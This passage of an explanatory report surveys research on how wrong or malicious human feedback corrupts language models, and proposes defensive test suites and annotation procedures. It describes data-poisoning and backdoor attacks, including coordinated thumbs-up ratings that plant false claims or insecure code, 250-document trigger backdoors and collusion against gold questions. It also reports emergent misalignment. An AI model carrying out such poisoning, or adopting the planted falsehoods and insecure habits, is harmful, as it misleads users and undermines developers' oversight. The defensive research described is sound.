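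Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose answers that were no better than random picks. Its own scores still kept rising as it got more candidates to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The scores had also come to depend more on answer length.

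Some studies replace labels with arbitrary ones instead of flipping them, so their percentages overstate how many labels are wrong. An arbitrary choice between two answers is right about half the time, so making 50% of the labels arbitrary is closer to flipping 25% of them than 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels arbitrary still scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.843 for clean labels and 0.532 for entirely random ones.

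### Errors that follow a pattern

People's mistakes depend on what they are judging, so Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels according to features of the answers, such as length. The table shows the results for a billion-parameter model trained with DPO on two preference datasets. Accuracy is how often the model ranked a clean test pair correctly. Win rate is how often another chatbot judged the model's answers better than those it gave before DPO.

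| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

With 10% of HH_Golden labels flipped, the model still ranked 94% of pairs correctly, but its answers had become worse than before training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the wide gap between good and bad answers in that dataset. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the model ranked pairs only slightly better than chance, but its win rate was almost as high as with clean labels. Perhaps the flipped labels taught it a style that the judge happened to favor. A tester therefore can't infer answer quality from ranking accuracy or vice versa, and can't assume that a noise rate that is safe for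 one dataset is safe for another.

Studies differ on whether errors are especially harmful when the two answers are nearly equal. Gao and colleagues simulated a judge who errs mostly on these close pairs, and found about the same harm as from random errors at the same rate. Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. These results are compatible. Gao's judge got a close pair wrong at most about half the time, which only removes information, while Wu's reversal consistently trained the model toward the opposite of the original labels. I find it harder to explain why reversing the clearest 30% of pairs left Wu's signal largely intact, since those reversed labels should contradict a good model most strongly. Both of Wu's reward models were small, so I would want to see this result repeated on larger ones.

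Annotators may not notice when their labels are reversed. Wu showed 50 online annotators an answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. The annotators noticed 9% of the swaps. Software bugs can also reverse labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

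### Coordinated feedback

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker with only an ordinary user's access could teach a chatbot something false through its feedback buttons. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each and reported their main results for one, Zephyr. Most runs used KTO, a training method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. The percentages below are the share of answers that contained or endorsed what the attacker wanted.

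| Bad ratings | Target | Method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,000 | Invented fact | KTO | 65% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| 200 of 2,000 | False financial news | KTO | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| 100 among 10,000 ordinary ones | False financial news | KTO | 73% (34% before) | Not reported |
| 200 of 2,000 | Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
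| 5,000 of 10,000 | False claims | KTO | Not reported | 16% |
| 200 of 2,000 | Invented fact | DPO | 11% | 5% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge exam hardly changed. In the run on the invented fact, they stayed around 60%, compared with 63% before training, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed that the model now endorsed a falsehood in most multiple-choice answers.

The multiple-choice results overstate the danger for ordinary conversation. Each question offered the false claim next to the true one, and a model can pick a falsehood from a list without producing it unprompted. When the researchers asked open questions, the model mostly returned to its earlier answers, and even with half of the data poisoned it gave the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen a model's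 existing habits than overwrite its knowledge. If so, companies should be more concerned about feedback that affects security defaults than about feedback that teaches false claims about invented animals.

When the researchers put bad examples directly into the training data, the model gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. A dishonest employee with access to the training data could therefore do much more damage than a user with the same number of examples.

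Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far from 65%. A later experiment suggests why they differ. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained through DPO came to prefer the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but produced the unwanted behaviour much less often on new prompts. DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above the other, which the model can do without becoming likely to write either. A test with one training method is therefore weak evidence about another, though this doesn't make DPO safe.

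Hillel and colleagues didn't attack the training of any commercial system. Companies may filter feedback or limit how much one account can contribute, and their models are much larger than the ones tested. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how easily it would work on a commercial product.

### Number or share

Hillel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of bad ratings and much less on their share of the data. If they are right, a company can't protect a model just by adding honest feedback.

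*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) gives the best evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents in the training data that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. In fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, the number of bad examples still mattered most when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger in some runs. None of these experiments used preference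 labels.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, prove results about preference training that seem to point the other way. In their upper bounds, the number of poisoned pairs grows with the number of clean ones. But an upper bound says how many pairs are enough for an attack, so it can't show that fewer would fail. Their lower bound for DPO does say how many an attacker needs. Slightly simplified, it is

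poisoned pairs ≥ (λ / 0.28) × (distance − tolerance)² − clean pairs

Here the distance is how far the attacker's desired model lies from the starting model, the tolerance is how near the attacker has to get, and λ is how strongly training pulls the model back towards its starting point. A distant target can therefore require a large poisoned set. If the first term is 5,000 and there are 1,000 clean pairs, the attacker needs at least 4,000 poisoned ones. With 10,000 clean pairs, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge. The formula therefore does not show that extra honest feedback protects a model.

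The two papers also assume different attackers. Souly's attacker wants the model to react in one way to a phrase that doesn't occur in the clean data, so no clean example works against the attack. Nika's attacker wants to dictate how the model behaves on every prompt, and honest labels on many of those prompts can work against that. Nika's proofs assume a simple model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and an attacker who can create pairs of answers whose features differ in any way the attacker chooses. Souly and colleagues measured the effects in real language models, but only for a few kinds of trigger.

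Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study the same simple kind of model in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, and their analysis suggests how to reconcile the two sides. Flipping a label removes a push of 1 − p in one direction and adds a push of p in the other, so the total change is always 1, whatever the model has learned so far. Random flips on unrelated subjects push in many directions and mostly weaken the overall signal, while coordinated flips push in the same direction and add up. Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far flips can move a model trained with a defended version of DPO. The limit rises with the share of flipped labels and is higher when the remaining labels constrain the model only weakly.

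I therefore think what matters is the share of bad ratings among all ratings on the same subject. A hundred bad ratings among 10,000 honest ones are about 1% of the data. If only 20 of the honest ratings concern the attacked subject, the bad ones make up 83% of the feedback on it, and another 10,000 ratings about cooking won't change that. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. An experiment could test this explanation by adding honest ratings on the attacked subject in one run and the same number on other subjects in another. None of these papers reports that comparison.

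### Whether narrow bad feedback spreads

Bad training examples on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions after being trained on insecure code or wrong medical advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI produced the effect in GPT-4o with wrong advice in several fields, including car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, and annotators are more likely to miss subtle errors. The effect also appeared when an automatic grader rewarded a model for bad advice during reinforcement learning. This experiment is the closest of these to training with a reward model that has learned from bad preference labels.

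The same paper gives reasons not to expect broad misalignment from every mistake. Its extent depended on the fraction of wrong examples, and further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Supervisors' ordinary mistakes are probably more like that data than like deliberately wrong advice.

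Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it. With medical data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that many claims about which data do the most harm overlook simple settings such as the learning rate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a comparison of several special training penalties, none of which fully kept the bad behaviour within its original subject.

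A company therefore has to test for spread with its own model and training settings. The general-knowledge exam that Hillel and colleagues used wouldn't have detected it. Because the effect depends on the fraction of bad data, a large batch of bad labels or a faulty grader seems more likely to cause it than a few hostile users. But most of this research trained models directly on bad answers, and we don't yet know whether poisoned ratings from users would have the same effect.

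### What the test suite must contain

Benchmark scores can rise even as targeted damage to a model grows. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, after 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, the unwanted behaviour became more common in both models, but their helpfulness scores also rose, by 18 points for one of them. Even when damage lowers a score, averaging can hide the drop, just as an image classifier's average accuracy can hide its failure on one bird species.

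The suite below starts from feedback that the developer has checked as carefully as she can, and adds known errors.

| Wrong feedback | Amount | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels | Win rate against the starting model, and the gap between scores for good and bad answers |
| Flips that follow a feature, such as length | 10% and 20% | The same, and whether the model now favours that feature |
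| Reversal of the closest pairs | 10% and 30% | Accuracy on close and clear pairs separately |
| Support for one false claim | 100 and 250 ratings among 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 honest ones | Multiple-choice and open-ended answers about the claim |
| The same, with extra honest ratings | 1,000 more on the attacked subject, then 1,000 more on other subjects | Which addition reduces the damage |
| Support for a bad habit the model already has | As for the false claim | How often the habit appears in ordinary tasks |
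| Wrong advice in one field | 10%, 50% and 100% of the labels in that field | Harmful answers in unrelated fields, at several points during training |

Each training run with ratings that favour a false claim should be paired with a run that has the same number of ratings favouring the true claim. Otherwise the tester can't separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of extra training on the subject. The tester should also reword the questions and include related subjects, since a model may repeat a claim only in the wording it learned. People, or a reward model that never saw the corrupted labels, should judge the answers. All runs should use the training method planned for the real model, even if it is one that resists flipped labels, such as the method proposed in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026).

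These tests measure how easily bad feedback can change a model, but a model that passes them may still have been corrupted. A tester can only check the subjects she thinks of, and an attacker can choose a different one. The tester should start with subjects where a changed answer would be worth most to someone, such as which product to buy or whether a piece of code is safe to run.

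## Deciding whether disagreement counts as error

Researchers who flip labels for an experiment know which labels are wrong, but a company that collects real feedback knows only that people disagreed. If crowdworkers disagree with an expert about which dose of a drug is safe, the company can fairly call the disagreement noise. But some crowdworkers who disagree with the expert about whether a joke is cruel may simply have a different opinion.

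The company has to decide whether disagreement counts as error before it estimates anyone's reliability, because reliability means how often a person gives the right answer. Many methods infer the right answer from the labels, assuming each item has only one. Under that assumption, a minority that sincerely disagrees produces the same data as a group that keeps making the same mistake. Reward models usually rest on a similar assumption. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard version infers a single hidden reward behind everyone's choices.

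### One joke and a hundred annotators

Suppose 100 annotators judge a joke that targets a group to which only 20 of them belong. Those 20 find the joke harmful, and the other 80 find it harmless.

A majority vote labels the joke "harmless", and the stored label doesn't show that anyone objected. Few companies would pay for 100 opinions on one joke. If a company drew five annotators at random from this pool, the majority would say "harmless" about 95% of the time, and about one draw in three would include nobody from the targeted group.

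Weighting votes by reliability further reduces the minority's influence. Suppose the same people judge many more jokes. Half of the jokes target this group and split the annotators in the same way, and everyone agrees on the rest. The 80 then match the majority every time, while the 20 match it half the time. If votes are weighted by past agreement, the minority's share of the vote drops from 20% to 11%. On a yes-or-no question, the usual statistical formulas give no weight to someone who is right half the time, since that is no better than chance, so the 20's votes would not count on any joke. If the company then removed the 20, agreement on the disputed jokes would rise from 80% to 100%, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in data quality.

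Reporting the full distribution keeps the disagreement but not its source. The company would store "20% harmful" whether the objections came from the targeted group or from one annotator in five clicking carelessly. To tell these cases apart, it also has to record who objected. Careless clicks would be spread across the pool, so only about four of the 20 objectors would belong to the targeted group.

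A reward model's scores don't distinguish disagreement between people from a mild preference they all share. Suppose 80 people prefer an answer with a joke and 20 prefer one without it. The Bradley-Terry formula, which links choices to scores, gives the answer with the joke a lead of about 1.4 points. It would give the same lead if all 100 people mildly preferred the joke and each chose it 80% of the time.

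### What the annotators are there to do

Whether the 20 are wrong depends on what the company wanted from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under extension, they stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case themselves. Under evidence, they give the designers information they lack, either a fact or a community's opinion. Under authority, they form a panel that Coyne compares to a small legislature. They decide the matter as representatives of the population, and the designers have agreed to follow their decision.

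Coyne's concern is mostly with honest annotators, but each role also implies what a malicious one would be.

| Role | A mistaken supervisor | A malicious supervisor | May the company discard an outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Answers differently from how the designers would | Knows what the designers want and deliberately answers otherwise | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Reports something false | Reports something they believe to be false | Yes, for poor knowledge or a record of false answers, but not just for being outnumbered |
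| Evidence about opinion | Misjudges what others think, or misstates their own view | Reports a view they don't hold, or poses as a member of a group | No, because removing unusual views distorts the estimate |
| Authority | Misreads the question or clicks the wrong button | Votes twice, takes a bribe or lies about who they are | Only for breaking the panel's rules |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they considered it a reason to reject an annotator if he or she agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the researchers had shared the majority's view of the jokes, all 20 dissenters would have scored 50% and failed. Rejecting them is legitimate under extension, but the company couldn't say that the public had decided what counts as harmful for its chatbot. Coyne calls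 such a claim misattribution and warns that it lets designers appear to hand over responsibility while they keep control.

If the judgments are treated as evidence of whether the joke hurts the people it is about, the 20 may be right. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, because they bear the harm and have the most relevant experience. The 80 are judging without that experience.

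Authority is the hardest role for annotators to claim. Coyne argues that they can have it only if they are a random or representative sample and the designers have consented. Public feedback doesn't qualify, however much of it there is, because the people who press a thumbs-down button are self-selected. Even a panel that meets both conditions has to stay within a reasonable reading of the question.

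An annotator asked "Is this joke harmful?" could be judging whether the company would publish the joke, whether it hurts its targets, or whether a chatbot that everyone uses should tell it. If the instructions don't specify which, each annotator will pick one, and they may give different answers even if they agree on all three questions. Coyne finds this problem in many published instructions and suggests that it partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

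### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some annotators have no view on the question they are answering. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents, asked the same policy question months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Converse called these responses non-attitudes because people had no opinion but answered anyway. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback on chatbots contains many non-attitudes.

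In the PRISM dataset, researchers found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. For example, one person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and only one to a real but unsettled view. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally.

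A second test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. However, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, annotators rated one wording 15 points more harmful on average, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher thought unimportant.

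### Noise removed, or people removed

The most striking result in the paper is that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. This result depends on another measure of inconsistency, because nobody in *PluriHarms* rated an identical prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

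inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random

A value near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's ratings. The researchers split the annotators at the median and repeatedly drew panels of five from each half and from the whole pool. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

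The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The published figure of 18.6% may also combine two results. The paper's appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half judged them, and 11 (7.3%) flipped when only the less consistent half did, which adds up to 18.7%. If the figure does combine them, keeping only the more consistent half flipped about one prompt in nine.

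Some evidence suggests that the filter removed noise. Traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter wouldn't have singled out a demographic group. But the measure can't separate noise from careful reading. Suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about self-harm and five about office life. One gives 90 to every self-harm prompt and 10 to every office prompt, for an inconsistency of 0. The other judges each prompt on its details and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme. Her inconsistency is about 1, the same as if she had clicked at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful reader's ratings ought to vary. Someone who rates whole topics as dangerous will look both consistent and strict, which could produce much of the 13-point gap without any noise.

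The filter may instead have removed people with a different outlook. Li and colleagues found that some disagreement in these data is systematic. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. These effects are small. Annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. The filter mostly removed lenient annotators. A company could miss this because the demographic make-up of its annotators might look the same afterwards.

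A retest would help show whether the filter removed noise or people with a consistently lenient view. The excluded annotators would score the same prompts again some weeks later, and the filter removed real opinions if their scores stayed lenient rather than scattering. Researchers also need to compare the flips with those from randomly chosen halves, since some prompts near the threshold will change sides whenever the panel changes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. For now, a company that wants to exclude inconsistent annotators should judge them on repeated identical items, not on how much their ratings vary within a topic.

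### Keeping more than one answer

A company can train a model to predict how different people would answer, rather than forcing a single label. Fleisig and colleagues did this for offensive text with two networks. One predicts the rating, from 0 to 4, that a person with a given background would give. The other predicts which group the text targets. Together they estimate how members of that group would rate the text, even if most annotators came from outside it.

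Using information about annotators' demographics and online experiences cut the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 points. Using either kind alone cut it to 0.79, so a company could ask about online experiences and skip intrusive questions about religion or sexuality. The system also predicts how much annotators will disagree, which a company could use to send divisive cases to a human moderator.

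Predicting individual ratings makes most sense where the answer affects only the person who gave the feedback. Li and colleagues found that personalised safety models predicted people's harm ratings better than general ones did. Personalisation also limits the damage from a malicious supervisor, whose feedback would mostly corrupt his own chatbot, but it doesn't help with rules that must be the same for everyone.

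For shared rules, Coyne describes jury learning, which models every annotator and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury and in what proportion. A jury that gave half its seats to the targeted group would split evenly on the joke, whereas the original pool split 80 to 20. The developer still largely decides the outcome, but does so openly. Another method Coyne cites gives priority in training to whichever group the model currently serves worst. Both methods give people influence based on group membership. If people report their own membership, an attacker can gain influence by falsely claiming to belong, and genuine members can gain it by exaggerating.

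### Bad faith presented as dissent

Protecting minority views gives a malicious supervisor an excuse. Ju and colleagues describe a "safe troll" who marks every message as safe. If challenged, a real one could claim to take a permissive view of speech.

One way to judge whether a supervisor's disagreement is an error is to check whether they give the same answers later. This catches careless clicking and answers from people who have no real opinion, but a troll who answers consistently would pass, while an honest person who found the question difficult might fail.

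Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and give a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all the explanations without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. For example, one text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and an annotator decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5. She later rejected her own reasoning, although two other annotators accepted it.

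The procedure kept 749 of 878 distinct labels, and the items still had 1.5 acceptable labels each on average, so it removed mistakes without forcing agreement. It relies on people admitting their errors, which these annotators, three of them presumably students and one an author of the paper, had no reason to avoid. A liar would approve his own explanation, and he could have a language model write it to justify a label that nobody believes. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and validate explanations for the same task.

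The most useful reply is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Someone who insists that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa is wrong, whatever their politics. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to written principles by comparing two answers under each principle separately. If one principle favours "take an aspirin" and another favours "see a doctor", the annotator has to use judgment. If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, they call a vote for the other answer arbitrary.

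By this standard, human labels were arbitrary in 28.9% of such cases in one safety dataset and in 14% to 20% in another. These figures can't be read as rates of human error, because GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. When GPT-4o was also the annotator, the figure was below 1%, as expected when a model is checked against itself. The original annotators also may never have seen these principles. The test is therefore better for choosing which labels a person should review than which to delete.

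On a question of value, a careful liar can give the same answers as someone who sincerely disagrees. The company can still check that each account belongs to a different person and limit how much each person can affect the result. With those limits, one liar among 100 annotators moves the reported share of objectors by one percentage point, whereas deleting the 20 people who objected to the joke would move it by 20.

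### A procedure by type of question

The company should first rewrite each question until it fits one row of the table below. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this question to a representative panel, but it is safer to split it in two and let the panel decide whether the chatbot answers but not who won.

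Next, the company should show some annotators the same items twice. If most of them change their answers, the company should reword or drop the question, since no method of combining the labels will recover an opinion people don't have.

| Type of question | Example | Whom to ask | What to do with an outlier | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Check the answer against a source, then correct whoever is wrong | One answer |
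| Company style or policy | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Annotators trained by the designers | Overrule or discard | One answer |
| Community opinion | Do people find this word offensive? | A representative sample | Keep, unless a retest shows carelessness | Shares, by group |
| Harm to a particular group | Does this joke hurt the people it is about? | Members of that group | Keep, and ask for reasons | The group's answers, separate from everyone else's |
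| Contested rule for all users | Should the chatbot discuss this election? | A representative panel | Count the vote unless the person broke the rules | The decision and the size of the minority |
| Nothing to have a view on | How good is this greeting, out of 100? | Nobody, or ask only whether it is acceptable | Ignore small differences | Pass or fail |

If the company can't tell which row a question belongs in, it should keep every label and record who gave it. It can reduce the weight of a bad label later, but once it has deleted a minority's answers and trained on the rest, the remaining data won't show that anyone disagreed.

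## Collecting feedback with overlap, known answers and audits

Before labeling starts, a company has to decide how many people will judge each item, how many questions with known answers to mix in, and which labels a trusted person will recheck. These checks cost money that could have bought more labels, but each kind catches errors that the others miss.

### How many people judge each item

Suppose five annotators judge the same item independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

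10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

So the panel is right 94.2% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other panels, including some where one or two members deliberately give the wrong answer.

| Panel size | All 60% accurate | All 80% accurate | 80% accurate, plus one liar | 80% accurate, plus two liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | – | – |
| 3 | 64.8% | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
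| 5 | 68.3% | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% |

The first two extra people raise accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, and the next two raise it by less than 5. Nine careless annotators together are less accurate than one good annotator. A panel of five that includes two liars is little more accurate than a coin toss. The calculation assumes that honest people make mistakes independently, which isn't true of people who share a false belief.

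Colluding annotators need to judge the same item to outvote honest ones, so it matters who chooses which items each person judges. If 20 of a company's 1,000 annotators collude and the company assigns items at random, they will hold a majority on about one in 15,000 five-person panels. If people choose their own items, as users do when they press a thumbs-up button, all 20 can rate the same answer.

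### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with the real tasks to test the annotator. For example, a test might have 20 gold questions with two choices each and a pass mark of 14.

| Annotator's accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.8% |
| 60% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 60.8% |
| 80% | 91.3% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The test rejects most guessers and only about 0.2% of annotators who are 90% accurate. It is much worse at separating mediocre annotators from decent ones. Raising the pass mark to 15 cuts a guesser's chance of passing to 2.1%, but then about a fifth of annotators who are 80% accurate fail. Giving everyone a second set of 20 instead works better against guessers, because only about one in 300 would pass both.

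Crowdsourcing projects used gold questions long before chatbots. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a rule of thumb that 10% to 20% of questions should be tests. It put one in every set instead of relying on an entry quiz, so that contributors had to keep paying attention, and included questions whose right answer was no, to catch people who always clicked yes. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) used one trap question for every five ordinary ones, and rejected workers who answered at least 100 questions but got less than 65% of the traps right. For tasks where effort varies, such as drawing boxes around objects, *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than either alone. Warnings and bonuses improved it further.

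Gold questions don't catch a person who answers honestly on every topic except one. If that topic makes up 1% of the work, a random set of 20 gold questions will contain nothing about it 82% of the time, and even when one question does, a person who gets only that one wrong still passes. The company can write gold questions about topics an attacker might care about, but it has to guess the right topic. If it does, someone who always lies on that topic would get three out of three such questions wrong, which would happen to an honest annotator with 90% accuracy only once in a thousand tests.

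Gold questions also fail if annotators recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can exploit the small size of gold sets. Suppose 1,000 annotators each answer 180 ordinary questions and 20 gold ones, which the company draws from a set of 100. Five people see each ordinary question, while about 200 see each gold one. If ten annotators compare their lists, about 32 gold questions will appear on at least three of them, and probably no ordinary question will. The ten can then answer those 32 carefully and answer the rest however they like. The company can make this harder by frequently replacing gold questions and by showing some ordinary questions to many people.

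To check preference labels against known answers, the company needs comparisons with a clear answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question has an answer people are sure of and looks like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to pick the comparisons it is most confident about, and suggest that experts filter these. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the existing human labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

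This method produces gold questions with little effort, but it is partly circular. If the reward model has learned a falsehood with high confidence, the company will mark down the annotators who could have corrected it, unless the experts notice the error. The selected questions are also easy, so they measure attention more than knowledge of the subject.

### What a trusted person re-checks

In an audit, an expert judges some of an annotator's items again, and the company counts how often the two agree. This works well for facts. For preferences it is surprisingly inefficient, as Liu, Wang and colleagues show in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. Even on the careful items she may disagree with the expert, because tastes differ. The chance that they agree is

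(1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½). Here p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does.

If p and q are both 70%, c is only 0.16. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 10,000 checks, or about 440 if p and q were both 90%. Using real preference data, the researchers calculate that even an ideal test, which knew how many people prefer each answer, would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of their four datasets. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week. The researchers point out that a company that could afford that many expert checks could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

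Their alternative, which needs no expert, is to give the annotator some of the same comparisons twice. The formula for agreement is the same, except that c is now 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful person changes her mind. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats her answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated questions are enough to tell them apart.

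Repeating questions still doesn't catch people who lie consistently. Nor does it catch anyone who always clicks the left-hand answer, unless the company swaps the two answers the second time. Expert time is therefore better spent on errors that repeats can't detect, particularly false answers about facts, and the expert should choose which labels to check. Suppose an attacker gives 1,000 labels, and 10 of them are false. An expert who checks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If all 10 are among the 20 labels the attacker gave on a sensitive subject, an expert who checks five of those 20 at random has a 98% chance.

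### Paying for careful work

Companies can also tie annotators' pay to these checks. Both 2025 papers use a principal-agent model from economics, in which the company can't see how careful an annotator is, only how she does on n checked items. The company announces a payment rule, and she then decides how hard to work by weighing the expected pay against the effort. Both papers compare the result with an ideal case in which the company could see her effort directly.

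One common rule is a base payment plus a bonus for passing a test. Luck matters less in a longer test, so an annotator whose work is comfortably above the pass mark can relax until she is only just above it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss compared with the ideal therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If the company instead pays a little for every check passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no rule can improve on that rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half under the bonus rule and by three quarters under payment per check. One argument for the bonus, given in an appendix to the golden-questions paper, is that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the quality it gets.

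The same paper reports an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw gold questions that looked ordinary, while the other half saw the same questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

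| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only 4 points, and chance could easily produce that difference with 45 people in each half answering seven questions each. Every participant could earn the bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

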